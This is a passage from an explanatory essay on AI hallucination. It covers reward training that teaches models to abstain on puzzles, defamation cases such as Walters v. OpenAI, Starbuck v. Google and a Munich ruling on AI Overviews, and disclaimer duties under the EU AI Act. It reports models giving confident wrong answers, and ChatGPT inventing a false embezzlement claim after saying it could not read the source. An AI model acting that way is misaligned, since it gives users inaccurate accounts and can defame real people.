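Inability is a poor excuse for these answers, because a model that can't find a solution can still use simple arithmetic to check whether an expression equals 0.3. This check makes it unusually easy to tell when to abstain, and a pharmacy assistant has no comparable way to check a faint decimal point. The 50% cut-off is also debatable. Trying a puzzle with a 40% chance of success is reasonable if the model then checks its answer, so some of the 20% may have been reasonable attempts.

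Guan and colleagues got large improvements by changing the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a threshold of 50%. The models rarely refused and so had few refusals to learn from. The team therefore also rewrote failed attempts to end in an admission of failure and a short summary of the work done. Before training, a small Qwen3 model gave a wrong answer in 65.5% of the cases it did not solve. After training, it did so in 7.0% and declined the rest. For a somewhat larger model, the figure fell from 78.6% to 1.0%. The team reports that the models performed as well as before, including on Sudoku puzzles, which were not in their training.

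The results cover only puzzles and openly available models that are weaker than today's best. But they agree with what *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found, which is that models often answer questions even when they have information indicating that they should decline. To the extent that a few rounds of training with better-designed rewards can correct this behavior, a developer has little excuse for not correcting it.

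### The radio host and the disclaimers

A developer can warn users that any answer may be wrong instead of teaching the model to recognize its limits. An American court considered such warnings in Walters v. OpenAI. Journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation.

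In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes her several independent reasons. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

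Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would invent facts. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not challenge an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to prevent these errors "industry-leading". So the excuse she accepted depended partly on OpenAI's care, not only on ChatGPT's limits. Goldman notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard courts would judge it by.

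Walters had a good answer to the disclaimers. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", and argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid a defamation suit. Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but he also says that if disclaimers are enough by themselves, no lawsuit of this type can succeed.

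But Riehl had also received specific warnings. An analysis from the think tank AEI quotes Cason's finding that ChatGPT told Riehl it could not open the link he had given it and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. These warnings gave him a strong reason to distrust the answer he was about to get. They also weaken the excuse of incapacity, because ChatGPT correctly reported that it could not read the document and then summarized it anyway. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, mentions that the invented summary came only after several unsuccessful attempts to get one. ChatGPT had been right to decline and should have kept declining.

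Disclaimers also work unusually well for defamation. A false accusation damages someone's reputation mainly through the people who believe it, so a warning that stops readers from believing it prevents most of the harm. A wrong dose, by contrast, harms the patient even if the technician had some doubts about it.

### Courts that wanted to know more

Google relied on the Walters decision when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. Starbuck listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools had allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google argued that no reasonable person would have relied on these statements, given its warnings about accuracy, and did not claim that they were true.

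In July, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). The judge explained that the Georgia court had reached its decision only after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew. Here, nobody had yet shown what Google's disclaimer said, how prominent it was or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. Starbuck also alleged that he had complained to Google before the statements appeared and that it had done nothing. The ruling does not establish that Google defamed him, because courts assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. But it does mean that having a disclaimer was not enough to end the case.

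A Munich court went further in May 2026, holding that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, are Google's own content and that Google is directly liable for false claims in them (LG München I, 2026). In January, a search for a publisher's name along with the German word for a fraud scheme had produced an overview that linked the publisher to dishonest practices, apparently by confusing it with other companies. The court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims but awards no damages.

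Google argued that it had informed readers, through its "AI" label and links to sources, that they should check the claims themselves. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court replied that the overview reads as a complete answer. People who read it casually, as many read only the front page of a newspaper, have no reason to look up every claim, especially when nothing in the text suggests that it may be unreliable. Some of the claims did not appear in the linked pages.

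Google would also have had trouble arguing that it could not do better. The publisher complained on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced much the same text. But LG München I records that overviews in later searches included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that had a similar context. Google attributed the change to further machine learning.

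The law is far from settled. ASIS International reports that Google will appeal the Munich ruling. A few days after that ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, favors the Berlin approach and warns that Munich's could lead providers to suppress too much. The two courts applied different areas of law, but they also disagreed about what an ordinary reader takes the label to mean, a question surveys could help answer.

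A pending American case may provide a clearer test than Walters did. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a false claim in Google's AI Overview that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts as a result, and it is seeking more than $100 million. If it can prove that the claim led customers to cancel, Google would find it hard to argue that readers knew better than to believe the overview.

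### Warnings that help someone decide

The main objection to blanket disclaimers is that they apply equally to every answer, so they do not help anyone decide which answers to check. Suppose the pharmacy assistant reads 10,000 labels, 200 of them worn, and makes 80 errors on the worn labels and 20 on the rest. If the developer says that the assistant struggles with worn labels, a pharmacist can check those 200 and catch 80 of the 100 errors. If the developer says only that the assistant can make mistakes, the pharmacist can check all 10,000, which defeats the purpose of buying it, or check 200 at random and expect to catch two errors.

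General warnings still have some value. A developer cannot describe weaknesses it has not found, but it can honestly say that some probably exist. Someone who has never used a language model may also need to hear that it can invent things. Specific warnings can be as useless as vague ones if the developer lists every conceivable fault to protect itself. But a developer that knows about the worn labels and says only that its assistant "may make mistakes" has concealed the information that the chain could have used.

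Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The information must be clear and relevant to deployers, so a bare statement that the system can be wrong would hardly be enough. Because the requirement covers foreseeable circumstances, a provider cannot leave out an obvious weakness on the grounds that it never tested for it, which removes some of the incentive to avoid testing. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including article 13, so providers will not have to comply before December 2027.

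Article 13 requires providers to disclose a system's limits, but it does not exempt them from liability for harm those limits cause. The duty is mainly to the business that uses the system, so a patient may never see the instructions. Instructions written before the sale can cover worn labels in general, but the assistant itself has to warn a technician when it is unsure about a label it has just scanned.
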